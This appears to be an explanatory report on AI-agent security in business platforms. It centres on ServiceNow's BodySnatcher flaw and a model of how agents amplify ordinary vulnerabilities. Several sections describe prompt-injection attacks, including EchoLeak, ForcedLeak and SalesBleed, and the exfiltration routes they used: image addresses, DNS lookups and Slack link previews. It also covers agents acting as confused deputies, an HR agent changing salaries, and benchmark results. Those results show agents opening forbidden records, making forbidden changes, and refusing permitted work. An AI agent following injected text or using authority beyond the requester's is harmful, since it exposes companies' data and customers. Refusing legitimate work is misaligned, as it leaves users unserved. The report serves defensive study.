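A company might, for example, build its own chat integration that accepts an email address as proof of identity. Giving the integration a long secret that no other company shares would be a real improvement, but anyone who stole the secret or obtained it through a supplier's leak could still impersonate any employee, as in the original flaw. The company's developers might also build an agent as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. Costello recommends a second identity check during account linking, which ServiceNow already lets customers require.

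Costello told The Stack that customers' hands are "quite tied" when a fault is in ServiceNow's code, and that they can expect only guidance from ServiceNow when the fault is in their own code. A fault in a customer's code would not normally get a CVE record, so one company's discovery would do little to warn others.

ServiceNow had responded differently to an earlier finding by Costello about agents that recruit other agents. CyberScoop reports that the company called that behaviour an intentional design choice and updated its documentation. So whether a dangerous behaviour counts as a flaw depends partly on what the vendor says it intended.

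### Was it the most severe AI flaw to date?

Costello called BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date" in an article that also promotes a workshop on ServiceNow security and a product, AppOmni AgentGuard for ServiceNow. AppOmni says the product blocks injection attacks on agents and detects suspicious behaviour. Costello's claim may still be true, but AppOmni benefits if ServiceNow's customers are worried about their agents, which is a reason to look for support elsewhere.

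Press coverage doesn't independently confirm the claim, because it all traces back to AppOmni. eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* quotes Costello making the claim. ThaiCERT, which drew on a report in the trade publication Dark Reading, repeats it and attributes it to security researchers.

The flaw is not in dispute. ServiceNow credited Costello with finding it and rated it critical, and CISA judged that an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software. Its rank among similar flaws is much less certain. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a paper on multi-step attacks that begin with prompt injection, cites two earlier flaws with similar scores: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, at 9.3, and CamoLeak in GitHub Copilot, at 9.6. BodySnatcher ties with EchoLeak and falls below CamoLeak on ServiceNow's score,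 but ranks above both on the American one. CVSS scores can't settle the ranking because the order depends on which scale is used.

Costello has a better case if severity means what the attacker gains. EchoLeak and CamoLeak let attackers steal data. BodySnatcher could give them an administrator account, which they could use to steal data, change records and lock other people out.

The "AI-driven" part of the claim is more doubtful. A password shared by every customer and a login that accepts an email address are old mistakes, and an attacker could exploit both without a language model. The agent mattered because it was a convenient tool with too much power. A conventional script with the same powers, reachable by the same route, would have been about as dangerous. A TechInformed article that calls the case a breach that wasn't similarly argues that established security concepts still describe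 what went wrong. It adds that the CVE record's cautious wording is the safest basis for companies assessing their exposure.

Later events also put the claim in perspective. In June 2026 ServiceNow disclosed another security problem, which this time someone had apparently exploited. Fadilpašić (2026), in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, attributes the access to a bug in an API endpoint, an address where a platform accepts requests from other software. The Hacker News reported that ServiceNow had seen successful queries of data tables belonging to a "subset of customers". In July, Antipov (2026), in *ServiceNow уверяет*, reported that attackers had begun breaking into ServiceNow through a critical flaw that required no login.

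Then in August ServiceNow patched three flaws with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026) reports that they could let outsiders run code or access data without logging in. The article says the flaws are in the "AI Platform", which is ServiceNow's name for its whole platform, and flaws of this kind can be dangerous even without an agent.

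Costello's claim covered only AI flaws known in January, so none of this refutes it. But ordinary flaws were at least as great a threat to ServiceNow customers in 2026 as BodySnatcher. Costello told Security Boulevard in January that a major incident involving AI agents was probably only a matter of time, but the break-ins reported in June and July appear to have involved ordinary flaws.

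## Does an agent layer make an ordinary flaw worse? The argument and its objections

According to SecurityBrief UK, AppOmni presented BodySnatcher as a case of traditional authentication weaknesses becoming more severe when they connect to AI agents. One case can't show that this is true of flaws in general, especially when the agent software itself introduced the weakness. A fair test would compare the same flaw on two versions of a platform, one with an agent layer behind the flaw and one without.

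### A formula for amplification

Amplification is the extra harm a flaw can do because an attacker can reach an agent layer through it:

A = H(with agents) − H(without agents)

Each H is an expected harm, meaning the average loss over many attacks that use the flaw. To calculate it, take each system the attacker might alter, multiply the damage there (d) by the chance that the attacker succeeds (p), and add up the results:

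H = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

An agent layer can increase H by opening up systems the attacker could not otherwise get into, or by improving the attacker's chances in systems that were already open.

Suppose a company's IT platform has a flaw that lets an outsider pose as an ordinary employee. The company also runs an agent that can change data in three systems. Tampering would cost the company $100,000 in the IT platform, $200,000 in the staff records and $500,000 in the finance system. All figures here and in the table are invented.

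| What the attacker has | Chance of success: IT | Staff | Finance | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's identity, no agent | 30% | 5% | 2% | $50,000 |
| The same, plus an agent whose own account can write in all three systems | 60% | 40% | 30% | $290,000 |
| The same, plus an agent limited to the employee's permissions | 35% | 5% | 2% | $55,000 |
| The same, plus a script with the powerful agent's write access but no language model | 55% | 35% | 25% | $250,000 |
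| Full control of the IT platform and its connectors, with or without an agent | 95% | 60% | 60% | $515,000 |

Without an agent, the expected harm is 0.30 × $100,000 + 0.05 × $200,000 + 0.02 × $500,000, or $50,000. The powerful agent raises it to $290,000, so the amplification is $240,000. An agent that borrows the employee's permissions adds only $5,000. In the script, $200,000 of the powerful agent's $240,000 comes from its write access and the remaining $40,000 from the language model. An attacker who already controls the whole platform gains nothing from the agent, so amplification is zero even though the harm is at its greatest.

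In the formula, "without agents" means the same flaw with no agents behind it. Costello made this comparison for BodySnatcher. A comparison with a platform that never had the agent software would combine how much harm a flaw does with how likely the platform is to have one.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that agents generally make flaws worse rests on five premises:

- Agents hold wide authority.
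- They turn a plain-language goal into a chain of correct steps, so an attacker needs less knowledge of the platform.
- Vendors ship the same agents and default settings to every customer.
- Attackers can call agents by routes that the agents' owners don't know about.
- Agents' actions look legitimate in the logs.

All five premises could be true and amplification could still be small. A premise supports the argument only if it describes something agents add, because anything equally true of the platform without them contributes equally to the flaw's severity in both cases.

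### Wide authority

Goel, a Microsoft researcher, describes an agent that helps a company's software developers and works under company-wide credentials. Employees can use it to retrieve source code that they couldn't open themselves. An attacker who takes over one employee's account can therefore use the agent to get everything it can retrieve. Each part of the system works as designed, yet the stolen account gives the attacker far more access than it would without the agent. ServiceNow filed BodySnatcher under a weakness class that describes the same mechanism. TechInformed notes that MITRE, in defining the class, warns that extra privileges can amplify the impact of other weaknesses.

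An agent's permissions may understate its reach, meaning the records an attacker could access and the actions they could take by compromising it. In one of Goel's examples, an agent runs in an isolated environment but can start the workflows a company uses to release software, which run elsewhere with credentials for live systems. A business platform has the same problem when an agent with few roles can start a workflow that runs under an administrator's account.

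Goel's experiment also tested whether an agent would expose credentials left in its working environment. The agent exposed them in all ten runs without safeguards. This shows how readily an agent can misuse authority it inherits, but it provides little evidence of how many agents on business platforms can access such credentials.

The main objection is that wide authority is a choice. ServiceNow's agents and Salesforce's internal ones use the permissions of the person asking by default, and Goel recommends tokens limited to what the user may already do. An attacker who poses as a warehouse worker then gets an agent with a warehouse worker's permissions, so the agent amplifies the flaw almost not at all. Goel acknowledges drawbacks, including more work to manage the tokens and less autonomy for the agent, and these give companies a reason to choose the more dangerous arrangement. The premise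 therefore holds for agents that have their own powerful accounts or use somebody else's stored credential, but not for many others.

### Less knowledge of the platform

An attacker who breaks into an unfamiliar instance has to work out which tables hold the valuable data, how they are related and which changes the platform will accept. An agent can do some of this. In *Agentic AI and GraphQL*, on ServiceNow's community site, zackfanning recommends combining agents with GraphQL, a language for requesting data from several linked tables at once, because the agent can work out which data it needs and then act on it. An intruder using the agent would get the same help with finding data and acting on it.

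But this help comes only after the break-in, and getting in can take a lot of expertise. Costello had to reconstruct part of ServiceNow's internal design before he could show that BodySnatcher worked. Once a researcher has published a working method, though, later attackers may need hardly any skill. After the security firm Searchlight Cyber published a demonstration of a serious ServiceNow flaw in July 2026, another firm, Defused, captured an attempt to use it within days. The sender had apparently copied the demonstration. SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure* reports that Defused first thought the attempt was a variation but then found that it was identical to the published one.

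Attackers can also ask an AI model of their own to explain the platform, much of which ServiceNow documents publicly. Unlike an outside model, though, an agent inside the platform can look up how this particular company has set things up, including tables and workflows that appear in no manual. But it may pick the wrong tool or misread the request, which matters more if the attacker can't see its replies and correct it, as in BodySnatcher.

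The premise therefore holds for most agents that can use tools, but its effect is probably modest. It probably matters most when the attacker doesn't know the company and wants something that takes several steps. For a single well-understood action, such as creating an account, a script would be more reliable than an agent.

### The same defaults everywhere

An attacker who had worked out how to exploit BodySnatcher at one company could have reused the method against others, because it relied on a shared secret and a standard example agent.

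However, this is how cloud software works in general. The flaw that Searchlight Cyber found was in at least three releases of the platform, and a data exposure in June 2026 affected customers on ServiceNow's Australia release by default. Neither problem depended on an agent. Shared code also makes repairs quicker. Antipov reports that ServiceNow began protecting its own cloud systems one day after Searchlight Cyber reported the July flaw, while customers who run the software themselves waited more than three months for a patch.

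Shared defaults multiply the harm from a flaw by the number of companies that have it. If agents add $240,000 of expected harm at one company, they add $240 million at a thousand companies with the same setup. If agents add no expected harm at one company, shared defaults don't change that. The premise of shared defaults also doesn't apply to agents that customers build themselves, since an attacker would have to study each one separately.

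### Routes the owner doesn't know about

A company could have checked every channel in which it had published an agent and still missed the hidden route that BodySnatcher used.

Customers can be just as unaware of routes that don't involve agents. In the June exposure, an interface that ServiceNow managed accepted requests without a login for at least several days. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in SC Media's *ServiceNow says security researchers, not hackers, accessed data* that customers whose instances ServiceNow hosts could not close the interface themselves.

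Agents do add routes, because vendors build new interfaces so that chat tools and other companies' agents can call the agents. Each interface is another place where a login check can fail. Nobody has published a count of these interfaces or their faults, so BodySnatcher remains the main evidence that the concern is more than theoretical. The risk also depends on what an attacker can reach through a route. TechInformed reports that AppOmni advises companies to approve agents before use and remove those they no longer need. That wouldn't close an unknown route, but it would leave less for an attacker to reach through it.

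### Actions that look legitimate

When an agent acts for an impersonated employee, as in BodySnatcher, the platform records an approved agent doing permitted work for a real user.

The June exposure, which involved no agent, was hard to spot for a different reason. The system had no user to record, so it logged the requests under its guest account. Krell said the entries looked like routine activity by a user with few privileges, and that security staff would "scroll right past the evidence" unless they knew what to filter for.

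An attack through an agent could even leave better evidence than a direct attack on the database, because the agent can record the request it received, the plan it made and every tool it used. Goel recommends logging all tool use and agent decisions for this reason. An investigator can understand a plain-language request to create an administrator account more easily than a series of database changes, provided the company keeps the record and somebody reads it. Settling the matter would require knowing how long security teams take to notice each kind of attack. Neither case includes that information, so for now this is the weakest of the five premises.

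### Is the broad tool to blame?

Even where agents add harm, AI may not be the cause. A script with the same access as BodySnatcher's example agent would have been about as dangerous. More generally, Goel's analysis attributes many of the risks of agents to inherited authority and tools with too many privileges, rather than to new kinds of vulnerability.

Such scripts are fairly ordinary. In the GraphQL tutorial, zackfanning mentions integrations that load data into the user table as an example of what web interfaces do on the platform. zackfanning also has readers build a practice interface with the login requirement switched off, and promises to revisit that setting in a later part. The practice interface is harmless because it only returns fixed values. But a developer who copied the setting into an interface that could write records would create a serious security hole without using any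 AI.

The reply is that agents give companies a reason to build broader tools. A programmer writing an ordinary integration decides in advance which table and fields it will write to. A tool that can write to any table is most useful when something, such as a language model, can choose the table at the time of the request. Without the model, the company might never have built the tool.

In the invented example, the whole $240,000 would then be due to the decision to adopt an agent. If the company already had a script with the same access, reachable in the same way, the agent would add only $40,000. So the objection is right about the mechanism, and replacing an agent with an equally powerful script would remove little of the danger. But it doesn't follow that companies would have taken the same risk without agents.

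### When the attacker is already an administrator

An administrator can create accounts, change permissions and read most records through the platform's normal screens. If a flaw lets an attacker log in as an administrator, an agent adds little to what the attacker can already do.

BodySnatcher, however, let the attacker impersonate the administrator only within a one-way chat conversation. The agent let the attacker, who could otherwise only send messages, change records. The objection therefore holds for flaws that give the attacker a full administrator session, but not for those that give only limited access.

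Another, less obvious exception arises when an agent on the IT platform has rights in the finance system but the IT administrator does not. The agent then provides access that even the administrator's account lacks, unless the administrator could already use the agent's stored credential another way, such as by editing the connector.

### ServiceNow's ordinary flaws in 2026

If ordinary flaws already let attackers do the worst they could want, agents can add little to the harm. Eleven flaws that ServiceNow disclosed between June and September 2026 provide a way to check this.

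| Disclosed | Flaws | What an attacker could do | Highest CVSS score | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1 | Read data | None at first | Yes, by researchers according to ServiceNow |
| July | 1 | Run code on the platform | 9.5 | Attempts, possibly by security firms |
| August | 4 | Run code, change data, send commands to the database | 10.0 (three flaws) | None in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws the next day |
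| September | 5 | Send commands to the database, read and change data, gain privileges | 9.3 (two flaws) | None known to ServiceNow at publication |

Attackers could use ten of the 11 without logging in, although for several of them only in certain circumstances.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the unprotected interface behind the June exposure affected customers on the Australia release and customers on earlier releases who had changed certain settings. ServiceNow had received a confidential report of a similar problem on 22 April, saw suspicious activity from 2 June and restricted the interface to logged-in users on 5 June. It later said it believed that security researchers or customers doing their own research were responsible, and that the researchers had told it they kept no data. But AppOmni's chief information security officer, Cory Michal, told SC Media that at least one system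 linked to the activity also seemed to have targeted customers of other platforms.

TechInformed adds that ServiceNow did not disclose how many customers or what kinds of data the June activity affected. It says customers needed to check whether the exposed records included tokens or other credentials. Any such credentials might have let someone who could only read data in ServiceNow act in another system, again with no agent involved.

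The July flaw was much more powerful than BodySnatcher, which stayed within ServiceNow in Costello's demonstration. According to Antipov, an attacker could read internal tables, create administrator accounts and control connected servers inside the company's network. Searchlight Cyber described the result as full compromise of the ServiceNow instance and "all connected proxy servers" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Attackers Exploit Critical ServiceNow RCE Flaw CVE-2026-6875*).

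It is less certain that criminals used it. Paganini and Antipov reported attacks. But SecurityWeek, writing after Defused's correction, found no other reports of exploitation and suggested that members of the security industry might have been looking for vulnerable systems. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that the activity involved instances it hosts. At the time, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws listed only two ServiceNow flaws, both patched in 2024.

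ServiceNow found the August flaws through its own research and its disclosure programme, and fixed them independently, according to Techzine's *ServiceNow patches four vulnerabilities in the Now Platform and AI Platform*. The three rated 10.0 were code injection, a missing access check on a file upload, and SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to the database. The fourth, rated 8.7, let an attacker escape the restricted environment where the platform runs scripts.

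Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性* (2026) describes the two September flaws rated 9.3 as another SQL injection and a missing permission check that could let an outsider extract data and gain higher privileges. The other three scored between 8.4 and 8.7, according to *ServiceNow AI Platformに5件の脆弱性* (三村, 2026). Two of those three also required no login, and one of the two could let an attacker create, change or delete data.

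None of the public descriptions of the 11 flaws mentions an agent. That is weak evidence by itself, because the official description of BodySnatcher, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), doesn't mention one either. The lists of affected products are more informative. For BodySnatcher, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) lists the AI agent application and the Virtual Agent interface. Its notices for July (*ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)*) and August (*ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-857)*) list only releases of the platform, as does 三村 for September.

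The flaw most closely linked to agents is the code injection flaw in August, which was in a GraphQL interface. ServiceNow's agents can work with GraphQL, as described in the community tutorial, but attackers could reach the flawed part of the platform directly, without using an agent.

CVSS scores can't show how much the agents added. BodySnatcher has the same base ratings as the three August flaws. All four can be attacked easily over the network, without a login or a victim's help, and have a high impact on both ServiceNow and connected systems. BodySnatcher scores 9.3 instead of 10.0 because its entry also records that only a proof of concept existed. The July flaw also differs from the August ones in a single rating, attack complexity, according to The Hacker News. Three of these five flaws already have the maximum score, so it couldn't go any higher even if an agent made them worse.

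### Where agents add harm and where they don't

The argument depends mainly on agents having wide authority, which varies with their design. An agent is likely to make a flaw much worse when the flaw gives the attacker only a weak identity or a narrow channel, but the agent behind it has a powerful account or a tool that can change almost anything. BodySnatcher came close to this pattern, although the power came from the impersonated administrator. Agents also reduce what an attacker needs to know. This applies more generally, but attackers can get the same help in other ways. Shared defaults, unknown routes and logs that reveal little can also make a flaw more harmful, but they are common on business platforms with or without agents.

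Agents don't make a flaw worse when the attacker can't call one, or when the agents within reach can do only what the attacker can already do just as easily. The June exposure probably fits the first case, since the known activity consisted of reading tables. The July flaw and the worst of the August ones probably fit the second at most companies, because an attacker who can run code on the platform doesn't need an agent.

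Even a flaw of that kind can become worse if the company installed new connectors for its agents. Suppose the IT platform in the invented example had no links to the staff and finance systems until the company added the agent. Before then, an attacker with full control of the platform would have put only the IT records at risk, for an expected harm of $95,000. The agent's connectors would raise the expected harm to $515,000, even if the attacker took the stored credentials and never used the agent.

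## Flaws of the agent itself: text taken as instructions and authority used for the wrong person

An agent can do serious harm on a platform whose code has no conventional vulnerability. In a prompt injection, an outsider writes text that the agent later reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. In the confused deputy problem, a legitimate user gets the agent to use rights that the user lacks. BodySnatcher differed from both because the platform itself wrongly identified the attacker as an administrator.

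If an agent has only the permissions of the person asking, that person can't use it as a confused deputy, because it has no rights that the person lacks. The agent is still open to prompt injection, which lets an outsider use whatever that person can access.

### From Hardy's compiler to a salary request

The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, in *The Confused Deputy*, with a story about a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) at the company Tymshare. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operating system let it write to files there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

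The operating system had correctly checked whether the compiler could write to the file. But the compiler had some authority of its own and some from the user, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a particular write.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the equivalent condition for AI agents. They define a set R of permitted pairs, in which the first member may access the second. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target and both of these hold:

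(user, target) ∉ R

(agent, target) ∈ R

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has logged in but has no right to open the HR database, so the first line holds. The agent can open the database because it also does administrative work, so the second line holds too. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

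The same request from an HR director would be harmless, because the pair (director, HR database) is in R. If the agent had only the employee's permissions, the second line would be false and the query would fail. The request has the same wording in all three cases, so a filter that looks only at the words can't distinguish them.

An agent can become a confused deputy even when the person asking intends no harm. Okta, which sells identity software, repeats a scenario from the OpenID Foundation in which a chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel under the officer's login. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and the agent's answer includes executives' salaries. Everyone else in the channel can also read the answer, which would be a problem even if the officer had asked.

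For prompt injection, Siu and colleagues require that at least one source of the text the agent followed be unauthenticated, and that the resulting action not serve the task the user set. The text could be in "a document, tool result, ticket or page" (Salbego, 2026, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*). The second condition is needed because agents often have to follow outside instructions. For example, a user who asks a cooking agent to follow an online recipe wants it to follow the recipe's instruction about oven temperature, but a user who asks for a summary of customer emails doesn't want the agent to obey an email telling it to send the customer list to a stranger.

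### EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and SalesBleed

The first well-known attack of this kind on a business product was EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Labs published on 11 June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a user's mail and files to answer questions. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. According to Okta, the recipient didn't even have to open it, because Copilot could retrieve the email along with files from SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage services. The attacker could therefore reach material the recipient was allowed to read.

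When software loads an image, it sends the image's address to the server that hosts it, and that address can contain other information. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot wrote confidential data into an image address that led to the attacker's server, getting past a browser rule that limits which sites a page may contact. Zenity, a security company that studies AI agents, notes that Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated data theft through images with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in June 2023. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and said it had done so before any customers were affected.

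ForcedLeak followed three months later in Salesforce's Agentforce. Noma Security, which found the flaw, used Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a sales lead. The attacker hides instructions in the form's long free-text field. Nothing happens until an employee asks the agent about the lead. The agent then answers and also follows the hidden instructions, using the employee's access to customer records.

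Salesforce restricted the web addresses that Agentforce could contact, but one approved domain had expired. Okta reports that the domain cost $5 to buy. Whoever owned it could receive stolen data despite the restriction.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for agents' output on 8 September, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce also secured the expired domain again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. It didn't report any harm to customers.

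Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak adapted to Salesforce. The entry points were different, but both attacks exploited an agent that read an outsider's text, had access to confidential records and could trigger a request to an outside server.

In 2026 Zenity found the same combination in Agentforce again. The attack, which Zenity named SalesBleed, also began with a Web-to-Lead form. The agent that processed the lead could also read customer accounts, and in Zenity's demonstration it disclosed company names and deal sizes. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Zenity's warning that an attacker could have asked for anything the agent's search tool could reach, which typically includes contacts as well as accounts.

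SalesBleed got around the trusted-address list that Salesforce had enforced after ForcedLeak. The data left through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup can carry data in the name being looked up, even if no page loads. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) describes two ways Zenity found to trigger a lookup without a click. One used an image in the agent's reply, and the other used the preview that Slack generates for a link.

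Zenity also got the agent to post phishing messages in a company's internal Slack channels. Such messages try to trick readers into giving up passwords or other secrets. Some of the agent's Slack actions didn't ask the user to confirm a post and didn't show who had caused it. Employees who have learned to distrust email from strangers may well trust a message from their company's own agent.

Zenity reported the problems to Salesforce on 1 June. Salesforce fixed the bypass of the address list on 18 August, according to Poireault, and 三村 reports that Zenity confirmed the fix a day later. On 20 August, Salesforce added labels showing who was behind a Slack post. The last fix made users approve posts first, and Zenity could not confirm it until 21 September, three days before it published. 三村 found no CVE record for SalesBleed and no public evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

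None of the three attacks is known to have harmed a customer. This is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, because a stolen record would leave few obvious signs. The employee asks an ordinary question, and the agent reads records it is allowed to read. Criminals are also trying prompt injection elsewhere. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency payments.

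### What SalesBleed shows about the ForcedLeak fix

At least two other cases in Agentforce were published before SalesBleed. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed prompt injection flaws in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Attackers could use public forms to extract company data, and both vendors released patches. The OECD entry states that the flaws "were exploited in practice", but its text is AI-generated and describes a researcher's discovery, so it shouldn't count as evidence of real attacks.

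Salesforce's main fix for ForcedLeak limited the addresses to which an agent could send data. Outsiders could still put text in front of the model, and the agent could still read customer records while processing that text, so Zenity needed only a new way to get data out. Salesforce had been fairly open about this limitation. It described the address rule, which takes effect only after an injection has succeeded, to The Hacker News as a "defense-in-depth control", meaning an extra layer of protection.

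But the rule also failed at its narrower purpose, because data still got out. Zenity got the data out by familiar kinds of methods. Rehberger's Bing demonstration had used images three years earlier. Okta describes a July 2025 case in which Rehberger used Slack's link previews to extract data through a connector made by Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic withdrew the connector instead of repairing it. Salesforce could have tested its new rule against both methods.

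The fix did make the attack harder. In 2025 an attacker needed $5 and a domain registration, while in 2026 Zenity's researchers had to find a gap in an enforced filter. Closing the entry point would make the agent less useful to sales staff, who want it to read what a potential customer wrote. Salesforce could instead reduce the agent's reach by, say, denying it access to other customers' accounts while it handles a new lead, but the agent would also be less useful if it couldn't compare the lead with existing customers.

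Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025, between Noma's report and the address fix, the company also made agents ask for human confirmation before actions such as changing contact details, cancelling orders and resetting passwords. It presented this as a precaution against prompt injection for all of Agentforce's standard actions. Confirmation wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, which only read records and sent them out. It would have helped with the phishing posts in SalesBleed, but some Slack actions that an attacker could use still lacked it a year later, perhaps because they were added after August 2025 or didn't count as standard.

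### The HR agent that changed salaries

ServiceNow's security team found that an agent built for routine HR requests would change employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) summarises an Analytics India Magazine interview in which Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, described the 2025 test. The agent could call a function that wrote to the pay records. It wasn't supposed to use that function for routine requests, but nothing prevented it.

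Cross calls the method prompt injection. By Siu and colleagues' definitions, it was probably direct prompt injection, in which the person talking to the agent asks for something the developer's instructions forbid. EchoLeak and its successors are indirect because the instructions come from an outsider's text. If the testers were posing as ordinary employees with no right to change salaries, the agent was also a confused deputy. Cross's summary doesn't include whose permissions the agent used, how many attempts the team needed or whether the salaries were real, so the test shows such a failure is possible but not how likely it is.

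Casey blamed the agent's excessive permissions rather than the model. That is sensible for an agent that answers questions about holiday entitlement, which needs to read leave balances but not change pay records. The lesson applies less well to an agent that records approved pay rises, which would be useless without permission to change salaries. In that case, something has to check that each rise has been approved.

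### DeputyBench: leaving the decision to the model

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether models can make that judgment themselves. It contains 100 tasks based on office work, such as paying invoices, changing customers' contact details and exporting data. Each task has two versions with the same request and tools, but a fact in the company's records makes the request permissible in one and forbidden in the other. In one task, an agent is asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy requires somebody to verify the recipient first, and this has happened in only one version.

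The agent can call every tool in both versions, and the simulated systems carry out every call. A model passes a pair only if it completes the permitted work in one version and does nothing forbidden in the other, so a model that always refuses or always complies scores zero. A program, rather than another model, calculates the scores from the logs and the final state of the records.

Reading is also restricted in 42 of the tasks. The agent may open a protected record only under certain conditions, and it fails if it opens the record before checking that they are met. The table gives the results for the 11 model configurations. The two violation columns cover the versions of the tasks in which the action is forbidden, and the last two columns cover those in which it is permitted.

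| Model | Pairs passed | Only read something forbidden | Made a forbidden change or disclosure | Completed permitted work | Refused or deferred permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.0% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 85.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 54.3% | 45.2% |
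| GPT 6 Astra | 31.8% | 15.3% | 7.9% | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 30.8% | 16.7% | 8.1% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.5% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 55.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 13.7% | 24.7% | 16.7% | 44.7% | 53.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 63.1% | 32.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 10.3% | 28.0% | 32.8% | 59.2% | 36.1% |

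The two leading models are statistically tied, but they fail in opposite ways. GPT 6.2 Astra rarely does anything forbidden but refuses almost a third of the legitimate work. Gemini 4 Neon completes nearly all the legitimate work and never makes a forbidden change, but it opens protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases. It passes 10.3% of pairs on tasks that restrict reading, compared with 94.8% on the others.

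Neon always went on to refuse the forbidden action, so how bad its result looks depends on how much the earlier reading matters. If Zhao and Lin don't count violations that consist only of reading, Neon's score rises to 92.7%, while Astra's rises only to 64.8%. A company worried about fraudulent payments might reasonably prefer Neon, but a hospital or a bank might not, because its rules may forbid the access itself. Data the agent has already read could also end up in a log or a later answer.

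Models rarely made the wrong decision once they had the facts. Of 1,115 violations, 78.3% were premature reads and 12.4% were changes or disclosures made without the necessary checks. The other 9.3% were bad decisions by an agent that had seen enough evidence.

Zhao and Lin then wrote a second set of tasks, fixed in advance, to find out why. For some runs they added a short checklist of what to confirm, without revealing the answers. On the 12 tasks with restricted reading, GPT 6.2 Astra's pass rate rose from 86.1% to 100%, Claude Opus 5.5's from 66.7% to 100%, Gemini 4 Neon's from 58.3% to 100% and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's from 30.6% to 97.2%. These models could evidently apply the rules, but they often failed to look for them before acting. A company can write such a checklist for a task it expects, but would find it much harder to cover every request employees might make.

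The scores don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Zhao and Lin chose and revised the 100 tasks partly by how models did on them, to make the set difficult. On the second set, the four models tested passed between 65.3% and 93.1% of pairs even without a checklist. Real platforms would also block some of the forbidden calls, especially where an agent acts with the user's permissions. But the benchmark contains no hidden instructions from outsiders, so it doesn't test prompt injection.

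### Frameworks that check the tool but not the order

If the model can't reliably decide who may do what, the software that carries out its decisions could check them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether three developer toolkits do this by default: LangChain (treated together with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general frameworks for building agents, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the payment company's services.

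The study, from June 2026, distinguishes two kinds of control. A capability gate determines which tools an agent has, such as a refund tool. Per-call authorization determines whether the agent may refund a particular amount to a particular account. All three products have capability gates, but none checks the values in each call against a policy unless the developer adds that check.

- LangChain and LangGraph generally check that the model has supplied the right type of input, and then run the tool. Developers can add human approval, but it isn't there by default.
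- LlamaIndex checks that the chosen tool exists and passes on the values the model supplied.
- Stripe's toolkit limits the agent to certain actions and to the scope of the company's access key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and other details as the model gives them. The audit covered Stripe's public code and not any checks on its servers.

In a simulation with no real money, Mellafe Zuvic gave the LangChain framework a fixed model output containing an instruction to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out. LlamaIndex had the same flaw.

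This matters only if models actually propose such calls. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models that read text containing malicious instructions. The instructions presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. The averages hide large differences:

| Model | Group | Attempted the forbidden action |
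|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Cheaper | 100% |
| glm-4.5-air | Cheaper | 100% |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Cheaper | 98% |
| glm-5.2 | Flagship | 8.7% |
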